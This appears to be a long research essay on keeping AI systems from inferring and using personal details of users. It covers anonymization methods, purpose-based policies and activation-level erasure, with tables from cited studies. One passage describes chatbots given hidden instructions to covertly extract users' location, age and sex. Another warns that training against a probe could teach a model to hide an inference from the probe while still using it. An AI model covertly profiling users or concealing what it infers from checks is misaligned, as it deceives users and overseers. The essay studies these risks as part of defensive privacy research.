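In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 guess eight attributes, such as age, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn," and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where such turns are common. Its first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5 percent of the time, from 62.5 percent for income to 98 percent for sex. The researchers inferred the labels from the same users' comments and kept only those they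 were fairly sure of, but some may still be wrong.

They then ran the comments through a Microsoft tool that replaced places, ages, dates, organizations and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. Redaction worked best when people had stated a fact outright. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the easiest labels, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest, of which there were few.

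In the later paper *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), agents built on GPT-4 inferred far more, an average of 86 attributes for each selected Reddit user. A model that can infer such facts when asked won't necessarily use them in an ordinary reply, but a restriction on user information has to account for the possibility that it will.

### One message under each restriction

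Suppose the farmer from the carbon-tax example writes, "I'm 58 and grow wheat outside Enid, Oklahoma. Every June my combine burns diesel from dawn to dark, and nobody sells an electric one. So y'all tell me why I should back a carbon tax." A voter file lists her as a Republican, and the assistant's memory includes a note that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Each row of the table adds a restriction to those in the rows above it.

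| Restriction | What the model writing the reply receives |
|---|---|
| No stored profile | Her message and the note about warfarin |
| Memory off | Her message |
| Redaction | "I'm [AGE] and grow wheat outside [PLACE]. Every [DATE] my combine burns diesel from dawn to dark, and nobody sells an electric one. So y'all tell me why I should back a carbon tax." |
| Rewriting to hide style | "I am [AGE] and grow wheat near [PLACE]. Every [DATE], my combine uses diesel all day, and no electric model is available. Why should I support a carbon tax?" |
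| Model-based anonymization | "My work depends on machinery that burns a lot of fuel, and there is no electric version. Why should I support a carbon tax?" |
| Splitting the work | "The user can't avoid burning fuel at work. Make the case for a carbon tax in plain words." |

The first two restrictions apply before the farmer writes anything. The software that assembles the model's input leaves out the voter file and the notes, which hides those facts completely but doesn't affect what she types. CITP pointed out in its audit of ChatGPT that some account details may also remain in the input.

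A redaction program looks for names, places, numbers and dates, and replaces each with a label. It misses "y'all," which suggests the user is from the American South. A paraphrasing model removes that clue by rewording the whole message, but it keeps mentions of wheat and a combine, which suggest the user is a farmer.

Model-based anonymization targets the clues that remain. One model acts as an attacker and might guess that the writer is a farmer, citing her mention of a combine. Another model edits the message to remove that clue, and the attacker tries again. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) makes the editing more precise by giving the editor a list of the revealing words and the reasoning that links them to the inferred attribute.

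The work can be split between one component that reads everything and writes a brief, and another that writes the reply from the brief alone. *PSG-Agent* (2025) uses a similar split for safety. One component builds a profile from the user's question and chat history, and another turns the profile into safety criteria for the agent that answers. A developer could adapt this design to hide the profile from the component that writes the reply. The brief would need a fixed format with only a few fields, because a free-form brief could still describe the user, for example as a 58-year-old wheat farmer from Oklahoma.

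### How much still leaks

*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compared most of these ways of rewriting on comments by invented people. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, guessed eight of the commenter's attributes from each rewritten comment. It also scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. The usefulness score is the average of these three scores. The paper's anonymizer, also called GRASP, is a small one that can run on the user's device, and SEAL is an earlier one. The last two columns are for ordinary comments.

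| Method | Attributes inferred, ordinary comments | Attributes inferred, harder comments | Usefulness | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 78.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's redaction tool | 61.0% | 73.4% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.8% | 70.7% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Anonymization by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 46.5% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Anonymization by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
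| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 42.0% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 37.9% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 33.2% | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Redaction barely reduced the leaks, and paraphrasing did little better. Model-based anonymization removed much more, but even with the most private version, the attacker could still infer about a fifth of the attributes in ordinary comments and a third in the harder ones. That version also lost more than half of the meaning, as scored by GLM-5. The usefulness score understates this loss because the rewritten text was still very readable.

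The leaks also varied by attribute. In ordinary comments, GRASP's most private version cut correct guesses about location from 47 to 5 percent, but correct guesses about income fell only from 56 to 54 percent.

These figures are for single comments. A long conversation contains many more clues, so a chatbot could probably infer more than the table shows. Each full round of rewriting and self-checking with GRASP took 13.8 seconds, which would be slow for a live chat.

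GRASP learned by trial and error. In one version of its training, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalized it only when the attacker guessed correctly. It learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacker could still recognize them. Training worked better when the penalty applied to any confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong.

A disguise that did fool a chatbot would act like a false profile. In the NATO experiment, a false profile made GPT-4's messages much less persuasive than no profile did. But a chatbot that mistook a child for an adult would probably also teach the child badly. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh didn't test how well a chatbot persuades or teaches when it receives only rewritten messages, so we can't tell from the leak rates how much persuasion or learning would be lost.

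### What the model misses

Suppose a farmer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore back. Without a note about the warfarin, the assistant might suggest ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding when combined with blood thinners.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for a particular person whose profile o3 could read. The same answers scored about 5 for a generic user, 5 to 6 for people with few vulnerabilities, and 3 for people with several, such as low income, chronic illness and isolation.

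That comparison varied only what the judge knew. A second experiment varied what the models knew by adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. For the most vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale, while other users' scores rose little. If o3's ratings are right, hiding these facts from the models would make their answers less safe for the most vulnerable users. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the ratings against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact numbers.

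Users may be fairly good at choosing what to share. For health questions, the five facts users said they were most likely to mention included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most important.

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) seem to find that context matters much less. They searched for the least personal information a model needs to answer a prompt well. Their program hid every detail it could, then restored details step by step, first in a vaguer form and then in full, until GPT-4o judged the answer no worse than the original. In real open-ended prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7 percent of the personal details and needed only 5.7 percent in full. The smallest model tested, a version of Qwen2.5, needed 69.7 percent in full.

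The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhou and colleagues' program put the hidden details back into the finished answer before GPT-4o judged it. That works well for a letter addressed to "[NAME]," where the name doesn't affect the rest of the text, but not for warfarin, which should change the advice. The models were also poor at predicting which details they needed. They often chose a vaguer version of a detail they could have done without, so developers shouldn't rely on a model to decide how much information it needs.

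Hiding a person's style could also put an explanation at the wrong level. If a nine-year-old writes "i think plants eat soil coz thats were they live," a style filter might turn it into "I believe that plants obtain their food from soil." This keeps the misconception but removes the spelling and phrasing that showed the writer's age, so the tutor may answer as if to an adult. The trials of expertise reversal suggest that such mismatches matter, although those trials varied how much help people got, not how the tutor received their messages.

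An assistant that lacks context can ask for it. *HelpBench* (2026), which tested advice on privacy, safety and security, found that one in ten answers contained potentially problematic or harmful advice, often because the model didn't consider the context. The paper calls for research on when an assistant should answer at once and when it should ask questions first. Asking takes extra turns but lets the user decide what to reveal.

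A model can also get around the restriction by asking questions. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 chatbots a hidden instruction to find out users' location, age and sex during an otherwise friendly conversation. The users were simulated and instructed not to reveal these facts, but the chatbots still guessed 59 percent of them correctly. A rule that bans stored profiles but allows any question would therefore let a persuader rebuild much of the profile.

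### Why filters leave the objection in place

The farmer's objection that her work has no alternative to burning fuel remains in every row of the table. Anonymizers are supposed to preserve meaning, and this objection is most of what her message means.

A filter could delete what the user says about herself and pass on only "Why should I support a carbon tax?" The model would then give a general case for the tax. If she replied that this was no help to someone with a combine, the filter would have to delete that too. She would get a series of general statements, and the model could not respond to her objections about her own situation.

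In the British experiments, static 200-word messages had about 70 percent of the persuasive effect of a live conversation with GPT-4o. Hiding everything users say from the model might therefore remove less than a third of that effect, while making it impossible for a tutor to see a student's wrong answers.

Many objections contain no personal information. For instance, a redaction program would leave the objection about jet fuel and steel in the Twin Towers example unchanged. Demographic facts added little to persuasion in most experiments, so input filters may remove the information that is least useful to a persuader and leave the most useful.

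Some objections are personal, such as "My brother lost his job when the mine closed." An anonymizer could change this to "Someone close to me lost work because of climate policy." The model's reply might then be less moving, but it could still mention retraining programs.

### Rules that depend on the purpose

A fact about someone can be acceptable to use in a lesson but unwelcome in a campaign, so a rule can restrict how people use personal data instead of hiding it everywhere. The European Union has such a rule for online political advertising, and the European Commission says it has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using special categories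 of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs and health. They must also disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver an ad.

Under this rule, the farmer could tell a tutoring service about her farm without allowing a campaign to use that fact to target her. But the rule covers only advertising, which it defines as messages that someone normally pays for, produces in-house or distributes as part of a campaign. An unsponsored assistant that argued for a carbon tax might fall outside it. The rule defines targeting as using personal data to address an ad only to particular people. It isn't clear whether that covers a campaign chatbot that talks to everyone but changes its argument for each person.

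OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit using its services to create individualized or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before sending. Campaigns also can't use the services to decide which voter should get which message or to run a public-facing chatbot, but they can use them to analyze data and draft speeches. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) more broadly commits the company not to allow targeted or scaled manipulation. The ban on campaign chatbots is relatively easy to apply because nobody has to classify individual messages, but it doesn't cover how ChatGPT should answer a user who brings up politics.

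Anthropic said in August 2025 that it prohibited voter and campaign targeting. Its current *Usage Policy* no longer mentions such targeting in the section on democratic processes. This version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. It prohibits deceptive political content, concealed sponsorship, and manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions. These rules don't seem to prohibit an accurate, openly sponsored message tailored to one voter or an honest sales pitch tailored to a customer, although Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personalized recommendations of specific investments.

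Developers could design the filter to hide different information depending on the user's purpose. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only the personal details that the purpose doesn't require, and *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) sets the balance between privacy and usefulness for each task.

### When a lesson turns into politics

Suppose the farmer asks three questions in a row: how a carbon-tax rebate works, whether she would come out ahead, and whether she should vote for it. The assistant can answer the first by explaining the rebate, but to answer the second it needs to know how much diesel she burns and how many people live in her household. A purpose rule would let it use those facts to answer the second question but not the third, and by then they are already in the conversation.

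The assistant could apply the strictest rule to the whole conversation, but then it couldn't do the calculation, which may be the most useful thing it can offer her. It could also send the third question to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier messages. The "it" in her question would first have to be replaced with "a carbon tax with a rebate," and the copy would give a general answer. If she then wrote that she burns 5,000 gallons of diesel a year, the model would again have personal information about her.

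Both approaches also depend on a classifier that recognizes political messages. Suppose 3 percent of messages are political, and the classifier catches 95 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 messages, it would miss 15 political ones and wrongly restrict 194 others, so about two in five restricted messages wouldn't be political.

A company could instead let the model keep her figures and require it to present both the gains and the losses when she asks how to vote. She would get an answer that fits her farm. But the same input could produce a fair answer or a slanted one, so the company could check compliance only by examining what the model wrote.

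## Removing user information inside the model

Input filters damage a message to hide who wrote it. A developer who can change the model's computation could instead leave the message intact and stop the model from acting on what it reveals about the writer's identity. An AI tutor would still read that a child thinks plants eat soil, but its inferences about the child's race or gender would not affect the lesson. Some users might also get better answers. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that irrelevant facts about the user's identity made answers less accurate and less safe, even though the models' knowledge was intact.

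### Telling the model to ignore who the user is

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "ignore the user's race." This takes almost no effort and works on closed models. But the cues stay in the text, and mentioning race might draw more attention to them.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared such an instruction with direct changes to a model's activations. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of short dialogues. The dialogues in each set followed the same plan and differed only in the user's details. In one version, each of the user's five messages hinted at a demographic group without naming it, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa or playground games. In the neutral version, the details pointed to no group. Every dialogue ended with the same request for five movies.

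The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by late 2026. They measured how much the movies' plot summaries differed between versions, and had GPT-4o label each movie as neutral or as associated with a particular group. A human checker agreed with 93 percent of the labels for race, 83 percent for gender and 63 percent for age. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White did not change any model's recommendations.

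The team then put cues to two attributes into each dialogue and told three of the models to ignore one of them. On Llama-3-8B, this instruction cut the share of movies associated with the user's gender or age by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Mistral-7B, it raised the share of gender-associated movies by 5 points in one setting. By the plot measure, it also moved Mistral's recommendations slightly toward the stereotype in three of six settings.

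### Steering toward a different user

Steering changes a model's activations instead of its prompt. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the weights of their probes to steer models, and first tried to correct stereotyped assumptions. When male users talked about stereotypically female interests, only 46 percent of Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the user's stated gender and no other. Steering toward "male" raised this to 81 percent.

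To hide an attribute rather than correct it, the researchers steered toward the probe's "no information" class, but this mostly failed. After conversations full of stereotypically Hispanic interests, the share of Llama's answers that treated the user as Hispanic rose from 34 to 42 percent. Gemma's assumptions about gender became somewhat less common, though, falling from 40 to 35 percent for women and from 35 to 28 percent for men.

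One possible reason for the failure is that the "no information" class came from introductions in which users gave no personal details. Adding its weights may make a conversation look more like one of those introductions, but the model can still use the later messages about food and hobbies.

Steering too hard also makes the text incoherent. In one test, a male user asked Gemma for a story about himself enjoying his favorite hobby. At a steering strength of 200, which the researchers chose, Gemma wrote a sensible story about a man tending his vegetable garden. At 500, it put him in his "working son," which apparently meant a kind of armchair. At the highest strength, it repeated phrases about becoming a "successful son."

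### Projecting out a direction

Steering adds the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Projection first measures how much of a direction the activations contain, then subtracts it:

h′ = (I − αvvᵀ)h

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction to remove, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. *I* leaves a list unchanged, and vᵀh is the amount of *v* in *h*.

Suppose a model had only two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and the direction for "child" was *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of *v* in *h* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. At α = 1, the formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). At α = 2, it subtracts twice as much, which leaves (−0.4, −2.2).

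| Strength α | New activations | Amount of "child" left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| 5 | (−4, −7) | −8 |

Only a strength of α = 1, called exact projection, removes the direction. A strength of 2 reverses it, and a strength of 5, the highest Yan and colleagues used, reverses it and makes it four times as large. At that strength, the model may treat the user as the opposite of a child rather than as someone of unknown age.

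Even exact projection can remove more than its target. Suppose the model's use of simple words depends only on the first activation. Projection lowers that activation from 2 to 0.8, so removing "child" also removes 60 percent of the signal for "needs simple words." Projection leaves a signal unchanged only if its direction is at right angles to *v*.

Yan and colleagues found their directions by subtracting a model's activations in the neutral dialogue from its activations in the matching dialogue with cues. The size of this difference often predicted how much the recommendations would change, with correlations of up to 0.87. They averaged the differences over many dialogues to get one direction per attribute and removed any part that overlapped with the other attribute in the dialogue.

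### What projection did to the recommendations

The researchers tested projection on three models and three pairs of attributes, targeting each attribute in a pair in turn, for a total of 18 settings. By the plot measure, projection reduced the target's influence in 15 settings and did at least as well as the instruction in 16. On Qwen3-8B, its effect was up to 9.2 times that of the instruction.

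That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it divides a shift of 0.055 by one of 0.006. In the same setting, the share of age-associated movies didn't detectably fall. Strong interventions also tend to score higher on the plot measure, because nearly any change to the list takes it further from the stereotyped one. At α = 5, pushing the activations equally hard in a random direction also shifted the plots.

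On the movie labels, a stricter test, projection significantly reduced targeted content in only 7 of the 18 settings, even at the best strength for each. On Llama-3-8B, the instruction reduced targeted content in four settings where projection didn't reduce it at all.

In three of the seven successes, content associated with the other attribute stayed the same. The table shows six of the seven successes, measured in percentage points of the movies recommended.

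| Model | Cues in the dialogue | Attribute removed | Change in its content | Change in the other attribute's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Gender | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Age | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −13.0 | −10.4 |
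| Qwen3-8B | Gender and age | Gender | −3.0 | −12.8 |

The first row is the best evidence that a developer can remove one attribute without affecting another. Each list has five movies, so the change in that row amounts to nearly one fewer gender-associated movie per list. In the last row, removing gender affected age-associated content four times as much as gender-associated content. Yan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B may represent several attributes along a shared identity axis. If so, removing any one of them would weaken the others.

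These results come from picking the best strength in each setting. At exact projection, targeted content fell significantly in only three settings.

Overlapping cues also make removal less effective. When a dialogue had cues to two attributes, their combined effect on the recommendations was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If each cue alone would shift a list by 10 units, both together would shift it by about 13. Removing one cue completely would reduce the shift only to 10, or by about a quarter.

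Yan and colleagues treat projection as a way to study causes and don't consider it ready for products. They point out that age-appropriate recommendations can protect a child, so removing age cues could remove useful adaptation along with the stereotypes. A tutor has even more reason to adapt to a child's age.

### What an averaged direction leaves behind

Averaging over many dialogues keeps only what they have in common. Yan and colleagues could reconstruct much of the activation change caused by two cues together from the changes that each cue caused alone in the same scenario. The average fit was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect, but it dropped to 0.10 when they used the changes from a different dialogue with the same kinds of cue.

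Averaging may lose the details about a user that matter most for persuasion. Conversations with many farmers might share a "farmer" direction, but only one of them may include the objection that nobody sells an electric combine. That objection would have no averaged direction, and projecting out race, gender or age would leave a persuader able to answer it. This method therefore probably has the same weakness as an input filter, although it still lets a tutor see the student's mistakes.

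### Erasing an attribute from every linear probe

Projecting out one direction often leaves traces of the attribute, because other directions can carry part of the same information. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to deal with this. Researchers train a linear probe for an attribute such as gender, project out the direction it relies on, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until new probes do no better than guessing.

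Each round removes another dimension of the data, along with anything else that dimension encoded. An early experiment on gender used 35 rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the groups' averages, blocked linear probes about as well and disturbed the rest of the data less.

*LEACE* (2023) turned the idea into an exact formula. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

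r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the overall average. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the direction in which the groups' averages still differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE needs to remove only one direction.

The paper also gives a more precise version that requires knowing each person's group. It subtracts only the part of the activations that group membership predicts. A company could use it to hide a user's age from its chatbot, but only if the company already knew that age.

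Erasing an attribute is harder when it is correlated with something the model needs. Suppose we want to erase age, and one activation is 1 if a user understands fractions and 0 if not. If 80 percent of adults and 20 percent of children understand fractions, the activation averages 0.8 for adults and 0.2 for children. Without using age as an input, an eraser can make these averages equal only by giving everyone the same value, which also removes the information about who understands fractions.

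*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear methods. If a sensitive attribute is linked to a task, no eraser can hide the attribute both across the whole population and among people with the same task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task. In the paper's main example, hospitals may want to share processed chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube, but collapsed lungs and chest tubes often occur together. After LEACE, a program could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, and the images were less useful for diagnosis.

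He and colleagues then erased chest-tube information within each diagnosis instead, which recovered most of the lost usefulness. The same approach could help a tutor by removing age differences separately among users who understand fractions and among those who don't. The tutor could still guess that someone who doesn't understand fractions is probably a child, but it would keep everything it knew about what the student understands. A developer would need many conversations labeled with both the user's age and knowledge to build such an eraser. He and colleagues tested theirs on image models, and it might not work as well on a chatbot.

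A guarantee against linear probes also doesn't cover the language model itself, whose later layers do more than add up weighted activations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) notes that earlier erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear probes. The paper introduces a method that protects against these probes by reshaping the data in small steps, and it tracks how much useful information is lost in the process. Less was lost when the data came from more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated, so erasure may remove less useful information as models improve.

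The trade-off remains, however. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a method meant to erase gender from representations of short biographies while keeping each person's profession readable. The method balanced these goals better than earlier methods, most of which lost more information about professions or left more about gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also states that erasing a concept perfectly may remove other information.

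### Training a model not to infer

All of these methods intervene while the model runs. Developers could instead retrain the model so that it stops inferring or using the attribute.

Researchers working on "unlearning" in language models have mostly tried to make them forget particular training texts. *MUSE* (2024) found that unlearning methods usually succeeded but made the model somewhat less useful in general. Inferences about users may be harder to unlearn, because they don't come from any one text. A model uses ordinary knowledge about farming, which an agriculture tutor also needs, to infer that somebody who mentions a combine at harvest is probably a farmer.

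Recommender systems offer a closer precedent. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) describes training a recommender together with an adversary that predicts users' attributes from the recommender's internal data. The recommender learns to predict what people like while making those attributes harder for the adversary to predict. This works best during the original training. Developers who try it later may no longer have the training data, and the recommendations can get worse.

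No published study seems to have tried this with a chatbot. Researchers could train a model on matched dialogues like those of Yan and colleagues and reward it for giving the same answer to both versions. But that would also teach it to ignore a mention of playground games when the answer should depend on the user's age. Training against a probe could instead teach a chatbot to hide a user's age from that probe while continuing to use it, just as the anonymizer GRASP learned to disguise clues from one attacker without removing them.

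### Weakening the model's theory of mind

A more drastic option is to weaken a model's theory of mind as a whole. Two studies have done this to find out how models reason about other minds, rather than to limit persuasion.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affected a model's answers about characters' beliefs. They left unchanged those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the rest with average values. Changing at most about 0.005 percent of the model's parameters lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score on theory-of-mind questions from 67 to 43 percent, and Llama-3-8B's from 62 to 49 percent. Changing parameters at random had no such effect. These drops are the largest the team found after trying many settings.

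The damage extended beyond reasoning about minds. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 92.5 to 65 percent on questions about a character who has been told the truth and so has no false belief. The altered models also got worse at repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on a test of general knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to how these models keep track of word order. The parameters they found may therefore matter for reading any passage closely, and stories about beliefs may just be an especially sensitive test of that.

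In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) switched off up to 1 percent of the units in 20 models, choosing those that responded most distinctively to stories about beliefs and intentions. This lowered scores on theory-of-mind questions and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words) more than switching off the least responsive units did. Scores on basic tests of grammar and simple inference didn't clearly fall.

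The evidence that the damage was specific to pragmatic reasoning is fairly weak. Pragmatic reasoning wasn't clearly harmed more than performance on the basic tests, and some models also got worse at keeping track of objects in a text.

If theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning do share mechanisms, weakening them would affect both teaching and persuasion, and a grammar test might not detect either loss. For example, a tutor has to notice that a student who says "I guess so" may not have understood, just as a persuader has to notice that the same words may be a polite refusal.

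### Why a knowledge test can't detect harm to teaching

Yan and colleagues checked projection for side effects using 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, in subjects from elementary mathematics to sociology. Exact projection lowered the models' scores by at most 0.6 points, or three questions. At α = 5, the largest drop was 2.8 points, or 14 questions. This is good evidence that the models retained their factual knowledge and enough reasoning ability to pick an answer.

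But the exam has no student, and each question has one correct answer whoever is asking, so a model with no information about any user could get a perfect score. For example, a model asked what plants use to make sugar gets the point for picking "carbon dioxide and water", whether it would then teach a nine-year-old by starting from her idea about soil or by defining chlorophyll. The exam also doesn't test a tutor's decisions about what to ask next, how much help to give and when to go back a step.

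In the same experiments, the overlap between the new movie lists and the originals was between 0.76 and 0.89 with exact projection. At α = 5, it was only 0.39 to 0.59, even though the exam scores had hardly changed.

Exam scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. The instruction to ignore demographics raised Qwen3-8B's score from 63.4 to 73.4. Yan and colleagues think the extra text changed the prompt's format in a way that happened to suit the model, since ignoring demographics shouldn't improve its elementary mathematics.

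None of the studies of steering, projection, erasure or unlearning described here tested teaching, explanation or persuasion after the change. They counted stereotyped movies, checked which groups appeared in a model's answers, or measured how well a program could still identify a diagnosis or a profession. The two theory-of-mind studies used questions with fixed answers. A developer who projected out "child" could therefore estimate the effect on movie recommendations, but would have no measurement of whether children learned less from the altered model or whether it became less persuasive to them.
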